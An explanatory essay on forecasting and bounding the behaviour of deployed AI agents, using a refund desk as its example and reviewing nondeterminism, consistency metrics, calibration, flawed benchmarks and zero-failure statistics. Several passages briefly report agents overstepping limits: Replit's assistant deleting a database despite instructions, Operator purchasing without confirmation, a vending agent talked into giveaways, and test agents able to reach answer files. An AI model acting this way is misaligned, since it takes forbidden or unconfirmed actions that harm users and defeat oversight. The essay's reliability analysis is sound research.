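# Predicting what deployed AI agents will do, and the cost of waiting until it can be predicted

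## What is there to predict about an AI agent at work?

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions through software tools to finish a task. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Tools are functions in other software that the model can call, for instance to look up an order, edit a file or send a payment. The model reads the task and writes a tool call. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next call. This loop continues until the model ends it or reaches a step limit. One attempt at one task is a run, and the sequence of actions in it is its trajectory.

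Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) decline to choose a definition in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products. They include a system if it works with little human oversight, pursues a goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, can change things on a computer, and adapts to new tasks. An agent that only handles refunds would fail the last requirement. It still raises the full prediction problem, because it chooses its own steps and those steps move money.

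A programmer writes the steps of an ordinary program in advance, and anyone who reads the code can work out what it will do with a given input. A language model can be part of such a program. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes these "workflows", where written code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, where the model directs its own process. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are more predictable, and agents for problems where nobody can list the steps beforehand. A company that chooses an agent for such a problem therefore accepts some unpredictability in return for a system that can handle cases nobody planned for.

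Staufer and colleagues point out that harm from a chatbot often comes when a person acts on what it wrote, while an agent can do harm directly. For example, a chatbot that misreads a returns policy gives a customer bad advice, while an agent that makes the same mistake issues a refund the policy doesn't allow.

### A refund desk with 10,000 requests a month

A retailer might use an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $60 each, or $600,000 in claims. The agent reads each order, checks the policy, and issues or refuses the refund. A few lines of code could approve an unopened item returned within 30 days, but the agent is useful for messages like "the box was crushed, my son opened it anyway, and only one of the two lamps works".

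A refund agent's run succeeds if the right amount reaches the right customer when the policy allows a refund, and if no money moves when it doesn't. This has to be checked separately from the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The same guide outlines a test for a refund agent that checks, among other things, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns.

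The success rate is the share of runs that meet the stated criterion. Suppose the refund agent's success rate is 98%.

### Five predictions that come apart

The manager of the refund desk might want to know whether the agent will get a particular request right, what share of requests it will get right on average, how bad its worst mistake could be, how it will affect the business, and whether these answers will still hold after someone changes the model or its tools. The success rate is a poor substitute for the other four answers.

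Imagine two agents that both succeed on 98% of requests. One has a 2% chance of failing on any request. The other always fails on orders paid partly with a gift card, which make up 2% of the total, and handles the rest correctly. A manager can predict every outcome for the second agent and send the gift-card orders to staff, but can say only that the first will probably succeed on each request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize the field's usual measure, average accuracy, because it does not distinguish an agent that fails on known kinds of task from one that fails randomly at the same rate.

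The average can also be easy to predict when the single case is not. If the random agent's errors are independent of each other, the number of errors in a month has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.98 × 0.02) = 14, so in about 95 months out of 100 the total is between 172 and 228. Insurers work on this principle. But it depends heavily on independence, which there is good reason to doubt when one model handles every request. A model that misreads one clause of the policy is likely to misread it for many of the customers it covers, so the errors come in clusters.

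Neither figure gives much information about the worst case. Two hundred wrongful refunds of $60 cost $12,000. Suppose that in one further run the agent enters the amount in cents where the payment tool expects dollars, and a $60 refund goes out as $6,000. That mistake costs about as much as a hundred ordinary ones, but it only lowers the success rate from 98.00% to 97.99%. Rabanser and colleagues cite real failures of this kind. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They exclude their safety measure from their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

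Even a full list of the month's errors would not be enough to work out their effect on the business. If all 200 are refunds that the policy forbade, the retailer has lost $12,000. If they are refusals of valid claims, the retailer still owes $12,000 to 200 customers, whose grievances may cost it more than the refunds would have. The effect also depends on how often the staff made errors, since a 2% error rate is an improvement if they used to get 3% wrong.

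Customers also respond to the agent, sometimes in ways that no test covered. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a system's business results with one set of customers may not carry over to another.

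Everything the manager has learned so far describes the agent that the retailer tested. It may not apply once the retailer changes the system, for example by installing a new model version or rewriting the returns policy.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation arises inside the model. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. In practice, the output varies even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent one model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first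 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

An AI agent's reply to a refund request can depend on how many other requests the server is processing at that moment, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server's order of addition depends on how many requests it is processing together. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, the resulting rounding difference can decide between them.

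The type of chip matters as well. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems differed by up to 9% across 12 such configurations, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

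Engineers can remove this kind of variation if they accept slower replies. When He forced the server to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers came out identical; in a speed test on a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 to 55. Cooper and colleagues have since reduced the overhead of a related fix that works across chip types. With repeatable outputs, a retailer could replay a disputed refund exactly, but it still would not know whether the agent will get tomorrow's requests right, and the agent would repeat any mistakes it makes. Repeatability also covers only inputs that match to the letter. One model's standard template inserts the current date into the prompt, and when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, that change alone produced different outputs on up to 37.6% of prompts.

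Customers word the same request differently, and an agent may handle each wording differently. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier draft covering 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that performance dropped substantially when they rephrased instructions without changing the meaning. Most of the models coped well with crashed servers and timeouts. This pattern is perhaps the reverse of what one would expect from software.

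Tools can cause trouble without crashing. An order system that starts writing dates as 03/04 instead of 04/03 returns no error message, and the agent may misjudge whether a purchase falls within the 30-day limit. If a payment tool times out after paying a customer, the agent gets no confirmation and will pay the customer twice if it tries again.

Long chains of steps magnify all of this. If each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the run, a run of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a run of 50 steps about 61%. This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their errors, but a mistake can also make later steps worse, because the model reads its own earlier output before each new step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced how this happens in coding agents. In two runs at temperature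 0, an agent had to add a method to a piece of web software, and its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run went on to look for the relevant class (the block of code to change), while the other went on to check the source code in general. The first run looked inside a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

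Runs usually diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory, though two runs that differ in wording can still reach the same result. With more steps, a difference has more chances to affect the outcome. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found the largest variance on complex tasks spanning several applications. A refund agent that needs three or four steps has fewer chances to go wrong than a coding agent that needs fifty.

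The remaining source is drift, meaning change in the cases, the tools or the model after a company has tested the agent. Gift returns rise every January, and fraudsters learn which stories work. The supplier may also change the product. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had fallen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three overlapping product changes. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to stop the interface from appearing frozen. On April 16 it added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code, and withdrew it four days later. The underlying model did not change. Ordinary variation between runs makes drift like this harder to detect. Anthropic wrote that the early complaints were hard to tell from normal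 variation in user feedback, and that its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

### Predicting a loss and bounding it

To predict an outcome is to say what will happen or how likely it is. An outcome that can't be predicted can still be bounded, which means making anything beyond some point impossible. For example, a parent who gives a teenager a card with a $200 limit may have no idea what the teenager will buy, but the loss cannot exceed $200.

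The retailer can do the same by having its payment system reject any refund above $100. The $6,000 mistake then cannot occur, and the manager no longer needs to know how likely it was. The rule has to be in the payment system, outside the model's control, because the model may not follow an instruction such as the one Replit's assistant was given not to touch the database. The $100 check in Anthropic's sample test is not a bound either, since it can only reveal an excessive refund in a trial.

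A bound covers only the quantity it limits. With 10,000 requests a month and one refund per request, a $100 cap on each refund still permits $1,000,000 in refunds a month, so the retailer would need a cap on the total as well. Neither cap prevents wrongful refusals, and an agent could stay within both while getting every request wrong. The retailer would still need to forecast the agent's success rate and its effect on the business.

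Delay has drawbacks too, because each month the retailer spends on further tests is another month in which its staff handle 10,000 requests by hand while customers wait. Delay also postpones whatever can be learned about the agent only from live requests, so waiting longer does not by itself improve the forecast.

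## How consistently do agents handle the same task?

A company's simplest check before an agent goes live is to give it the same task several times and count how often the outcome changes. Outcome consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of a task either all succeed or all fail. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that, given the same order and policy five times, approves a refund three times and denies it twice. Two customers in the same position could then get opposite answers, which exposes the airline to complaints and perhaps lawsuits.

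Two agents can both average 80% on a test of 100 tasks and still differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure that captures this difference in *τ-bench*, a simulated customer-service desk for testing agents. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged across tasks. The steady agent's pass^5 is 0.80, while the erratic agent's is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

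Programmers more often quote pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which reverses the ranking of the two agents. Over five runs, it is still 0.80 for the steady agent but 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 for the erratic one. Someone who can generate five versions of a program and keep one that works would do better with the erratic agent, but an agent at a refund desk usually gets only one attempt per customer.

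Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. A task contributes 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the figure means little without the success rate beside it.

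Testing an agent only a few times on each task makes it look more consistent than it is. In five runs, the erratic agent will succeed every time on about a third of the tasks by luck, and the formula counts those tasks as perfectly consistent. Its expected score over five runs is 0.36 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.49. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20 on average instead of 0.

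### Twelve measurements

Engineers in aviation or nuclear power define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents. People disagree about what counts as a failure, for example when an agent pays the right refund but skips the identity check. Nobody can list in advance all the requests an agent will receive, and the software around it keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues instead devised twelve measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, for four concerns that recur across safety-critical industries.

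| Dimension | Measurement | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar two runs are in how often they use each kind of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How many edits turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
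| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool errors, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with changed data formats, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Wording | Success rate with reworded instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones |
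| Predictability | Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

They applied these to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), on two tests. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which a general assistant has to find by browsing the web, running code and reading files. In the airline part of τ-bench, a simulated customer asks to book, change or cancel a flight, and the agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in exactly the right state. The airline test is more like the work of a refund desk. Only 26 of its 50 tasks were used, because the other 24 contained errors.

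The paper describes five runs of each task, at temperature 0 where the model allows it, but the airline results appear to come from three. The Princeton team's public dashboard page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 79.5%. That matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives 79.5%. The airline figures for other models in the final set also fit 78 runs.

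### How far repeated runs agreed

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the results for all 15 models. The table shows seven of them, averaged over the two tests.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
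| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean higher outcome consistency. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the success rate rose by 24 percentage points, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Google's Pro models improved on both. Claude 3 Haiku solves one task in six but is more consistent than GPT-5.5, because it keeps failing the same tasks.

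It is easier to see what these scores mean by counting tasks. On the airline test, GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 works out to 21 tasks with the same outcome in all three runs and 5 tasks with a mixture. Its record on GAIA is worse. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test gives it an outcome consistency of 0.60. If there were five runs per question, two runs picked at random disagreed about a quarter of the time. (A question with four successes and one failure has 4 disagreeing pairs out of 10 and scores 0.36, so the share of disagreeing pairs is 0.625 times whatever the score lacks of 1.)

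An early version of the study mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous. The formula has since been corrected, but the old scores show the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original 50 airline tasks, that share ranges from 38% to 72% across 13 agents. The agent with the highest share succeeded in only 21% of its runs. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest success rate, 59%, and its five runs agreed on 62% of the tasks.

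Two runs can also reach the same outcome by different routes. Suppose a refund agent looks up the purchase, checks the policy, verifies the customer's identity and pays. In another run, it verifies the identity first and then does the rest in the same order. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, in a list of four, so the score for order is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The difference matters if, in the first run, the agent shows a stranger someone else's purchases before checking who the stranger is.

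Real agents show a milder version of this pattern. Across the 15 models, the score for the mix of actions ranges from 0.77 to 0.90, and the score for their order ranges from 0.58 to 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary when they take them, which makes their work harder to audit.

Agents also vary in the resources they use on the same task. The resource score is e raised to the power −v, where v is the average, across cost, time, calls and similar quantities, of each quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. GPT-5.5's score of 0.84 on the airline tasks corresponds to a variation of about 17%, and its 0.61 on GAIA to about 49%. A retailer can budget for 17% fairly easily, but at 49%, identical requests can differ widely in price and in how long the customer waits.

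Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One proposed explanation is that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The comparison is hard to interpret because smaller models also fail more often, and failing a task every time raises the consistency score.

### Is the agent's own confidence any guide?

An erratic agent would cause less trouble if it could detect its own mistakes. After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100, then converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this method because most customers of the big AI companies can't see inside the models and have no other cheap way to estimate confidence.

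Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. The formula sorts the runs into bands by stated confidence (ten of them, according to Princeton's *Methodology* page) and compares the two within each band:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of runs in band b, N is the total number of runs, c_b is the average confidence in the band, and y_b is the share of its runs that succeeded.

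Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates runs that succeed from runs that fail. To measure it, one takes every possible pair of a successful run and a failed run:

discrimination = (pairs in which the success had the higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Random guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in run i and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Forecasters usually quote the squared error itself, for which lower is better. The authors subtract it from 1.)

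The steady agent shows why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose it reports 80% confidence on all 100 tasks. Its calibration is a perfect 1, since 80% of its runs succeed, but its discrimination is 0.5 because the same confidence on every task can't help the manager find the 20 failures. Now suppose it reports 95% on the tasks it solves and 30% on those it fails. Calibration drops to 0.90, because the true rates are 100% and 0%, but discrimination rises to 1 and the Brier score rises from 0.84 to 0.98. The manager can now identify every failure, which is very useful for deciding which cases a person should review.

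Calibration has improved from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude models generally did best, and that most agents were overconfident on the airline tasks.

Discrimination has risen in newer models on the airline tasks but fallen on GAIA. On the airline tasks it was 0.57 for GPT-5.2, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the success rate rose from 47% to 79%. The researchers suggest that the simulated airline customer's replies give the agent more hints about whether the task is going well than a search of the open web does.

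These scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing an agent's average success rate for every task also scores well. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, forecasting 80% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.84. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeds 80% of the time, but its own confidence scores only 0.81, so a manager who knew the average would have made better forecasts by ignoring the model's confidence. GPT-5.5's confidence scores 0.80 on GAIA, compared with 0.77 for a constant guess, and barely beats a constant guess on the airline tasks.

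This also weakens the paper's claim that its metrics are independent of accuracy. The constant guess has a Brier score of 0.75 at a success rate of 50% and 0.95 at 95%, even though it uses no information about individual tasks. Because the predictability dimension consists only of the Brier score, part of the measured gain in reliability is just a gain in accuracy.

### Rewording, faults and broken rules

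To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried customer, with abbreviations, typos and half-sentences. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, meaning its success rate fell from 79% to about 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 and fell from 47% to about 32%. Rewording reduced success less on the airline tasks, and GPT-5.5's success rate there didn't fall at all. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of ways an agent can approach each task. A reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, while a reworded question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

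That is encouraging for a refund desk, where few actions are valid. The drop on GAIA may also be slightly exaggerated. The published procedure removed stray formatting and very short rewrites, but it includes no stated check that each rewrite kept every detail, so some failures could be due to details lost in paraphrasing.

Scores for coping with faults were close to 1 for most models, but the test was mild. According to the paper's pseudocode, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, and the testing software automatically retried up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent as an error, so the scores are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when the payment system is down all afternoon. The changes to data formats were also modest, and the paper acknowledges that they cover only some of what agents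 meet in practice.

Recent models break far fewer rules than older ones. GPT-4o checked the records of the airline runs for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and exceptions granted under customer pressure. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives Haiku a compliance score of 0.359, meaning it broke a rule in 50 of 78 runs. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 5 of 78.

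The judge must have rated at least one of those five as high severity, because GPT-5.5's violations average 0.60 on a scale where low counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The study left out deliberate attacks, so its rates may be too favorable for a refund desk that deals with fraudsters.

### What the faulty test tasks did to the scores

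The researchers dropped 24 airline tasks in which *SABER* (Cuadron et al., 2025) had found errors. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining tasks, some answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling. Other tasks were ambiguous, or asked for something impossible because the date had already passed. An agent could fail such tasks by following the rules.

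In an early test, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had a success rate of 51.6% on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These figures imply a success rate of about 34% on the faulty tasks. An agent that is sure of a correct answer also looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. With the faulty tasks excluded, calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and discrimination from 0.62 to 0.75.

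Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability and safety for almost every model, but it improved consistency and robustness for only some. A wrong answer key can cause an agent's correct answers to be marked as failures every time, which leaves its consistency score unchanged.

In GAIA, by contrast, the researchers found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file stored beside the task or in copies of the test on the web, and they blocked access to both before the final runs. They also fixed a missing component that had made the agent fail every task with a spreadsheet. A retailer that tests a refund agent on last year's cases faces both risks, because staff will have decided some of those cases wrongly and the order record may still show their decisions.

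### Why longer tasks fail more often

The airline tasks and most GAIA questions take few steps. Over longer runs, errors compound. At the 99% success rate per step assumed earlier, the chance of completing a task halves every 69 steps. A refund agent that handles 98% of its four-step requests correctly gets about 99.5% of its steps right. At that rate, it would complete only 78% of 50-step tasks. To complete 98% of them, it would have to cut its errors from one step in 200 to about one in 2,500.

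Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task in human working time and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that this described the data then available on research and engineering tasks well. He suggested as the reason that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them sinks the whole. He left open whether the rule would hold for other kinds of work.

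For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, so an agent should manage 80% on tasks about a third as long as those on which it manages 50%. One can check this prediction because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes both lengths, which it calls the 50% and 80% time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% and about 3 hours for 80% in May 2026.

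A constant failure rate would give 0.32 × 16, or about 5 hours. The model therefore does worse on tasks of a few hours than its record on long tasks suggests. The 16 hours is a minimum because METR considers its tasks too short to measure anything longer reliably. A higher true figure would widen the gap.

Differences between tasks could explain the mismatch even if Ord is right about each kind of task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of 3 hours on 35% of tasks and 40 hours on the rest. Its success rate on 3-hour tasks would be 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.95 = 79%. On 16-hour tasks, it would fail almost all of the first kind and succeed on 76% of the second, for an overall success rate of 50%. Both rates are close to METR's figures. An agent that repairs its early mistakes could also produce a similar curve.

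Either way, the half-life is a poor basis for predicting high success rates on short tasks. For a 98% success rate, the formula gives a maximum task length of 0.029 × 16 hours, or 28 minutes. It already overestimates the maximum length at 80%, so 28 minutes is probably too long. METR's tasks also come mainly from software work, so we can't assume the figure applies to refunds.

GAIA's questions have three levels of difficulty. Success rates fell on harder questions, but consistency rose for some models and fell for others. Some agents failed the hard questions every time, which counts as consistent. Gemini models and many Claude models also took far more actions on hard questions, and for most models the cost became harder to predict.

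### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues sum up their results as two years of rapid gains in accuracy and small gains in reliability. How small the reliability gains look depends on the scale. Their overall reliability score, which excludes safety, is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, closing about half of the gap to a perfect score, while accuracy closed about three quarters of its gap. Robustness started at 0.92, so it had little room to improve. The individual measurements support their claim better than the overall score does, particularly GPT-5.5's outcome consistency and the decline in discrimination on GAIA.

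The paper argues that reliability needs separate attention because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two equally accurate models can still differ in consistency, as the steady and the erratic agent do. It accepts that a model that is always right would also always be consistent.

This reply understates the objection, at least for outcome consistency. An agent with average success rate a can't have a true consistency below (2a − 1)². For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the minimum is 0.36, which leaves a wide range of possible values. For the refund agent, at 98%, the minimum is 0.92, and two runs of the same request would have different outcomes at most 3.9% of the time. Better models will therefore eliminate most of the inconsistency that this formula can detect.

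Even when an erratic agent is 98% accurate, its remaining errors are hard to find because they aren't confined to one group of requests, like the gift-card orders, that the retailer could send to staff.

The other objection is that variety can be useful. A brainstorming tool is useless if it gives the same ideas every time, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and advise users to drop or reweight the measurements that don't suit their purpose. At a refund desk, it would be reasonable to ignore most variation in the order of actions, as long as the identity check comes first.

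Variation in outcomes can also be useful. If the erratic agent from the start of this section works out each case five times and the software acts on the majority answer, that answer will be right 94% of the time instead of 80%, provided the runs are independent. The steady agent stays at 80% because it repeats its mistakes in every run. The retailer would have to take the vote before any money moves and pay for five runs per request. The gain would be smaller if the agent misread the policy the same way in several runs.

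This evidence comes from two tests, each with a single scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its steps. The same model could have a different profile with a different scaffold, and there are plans to repeat the work with products such as Claude Code. The tests ran at temperature 0, which removes one source of variation, so agents that run at higher settings may be less consistent than these results suggest. The airline test is also very small. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists scores of 82.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%. Those scores are 64, 63 and 62 successes in 78 runs.

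## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

A test with 26 tasks, like the airline test, can reveal an agent's common failures, but it will almost never reveal one that happens once in 10,000 requests. The refund desk would see about one such failure a month, which matters if the failure is serious, such as a refund sent to the wrong person. By contrast, if the agent's success rate is 98%, a test of 300 requests will turn up about 6 ordinary errors.

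Suppose the retailer runs the agent on n past requests and it never pays the wrong person. If the true rate of wrong payments is p and the requests are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn = ln 20, or about 3, and the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this formula to Hanley and recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure.

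After 300 clean tests, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is 1%, so the agent could still be making 100 wrong payments a month. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the retailer needs 30,000 clean tests, as many as the requests the desk receives in three months.

A good agent may well fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of handling 30,000 requests without a wrong payment. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. The agent can still pass after one wrong payment, but the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure.

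The limit is also a poor estimate of what will happen. A manager who budgets for 100 wrong payments of $60 a month, or $6,000, is budgeting for close to the worst rate that the test allows. Estimating the likely rate requires an assumption about how good the agent was before the test, and after only 300 clean results the estimate still depends on that assumption. If the manager assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the estimate is 1/302, or 33 wrong payments a month. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.5/301, or 17, though both are supposed to represent ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not happened yet, warns about this disagreement. It recommends using what is actually known about the event, because a cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions later. For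 example, a retailer that budgets $6,000 a month for errors might reject an agent that would have cost it $1,000.

### Thirty years of the same problem in software

Engineers ran into this limit when they began to put software in charge of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli started from the same model, in which a program that fails on each input with probability p will fail at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 63% over a month of refund requests. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, engineers would wait 114 years on average to see the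 first failure.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini analyzed the test record of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first and get fixed. Those that remain take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of operation.

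Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer knows nothing else about the system, and it has run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. After 300 clean tests, the refund agent has an even chance of paying the wrong person within the next 300 requests, which is less than a day's traffic. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a long record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was often strong enough for software, since nobody had a good measure of how similar two programs are.

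Engineers can test a refund desk's agent much faster than it runs in service, which is a big advantage over an aircraft. Butler and Finelli noted that a system which can be tested this way, and which receives few inputs, could in theory meet even the one-in-a-billion standard in a reasonable time. A retailer with three months of old requests on file can run the agent on all 30,000 of them in parallel, perhaps in a day. But someone has to decide whether each result was right, which at five minutes a case would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of work for one employee.

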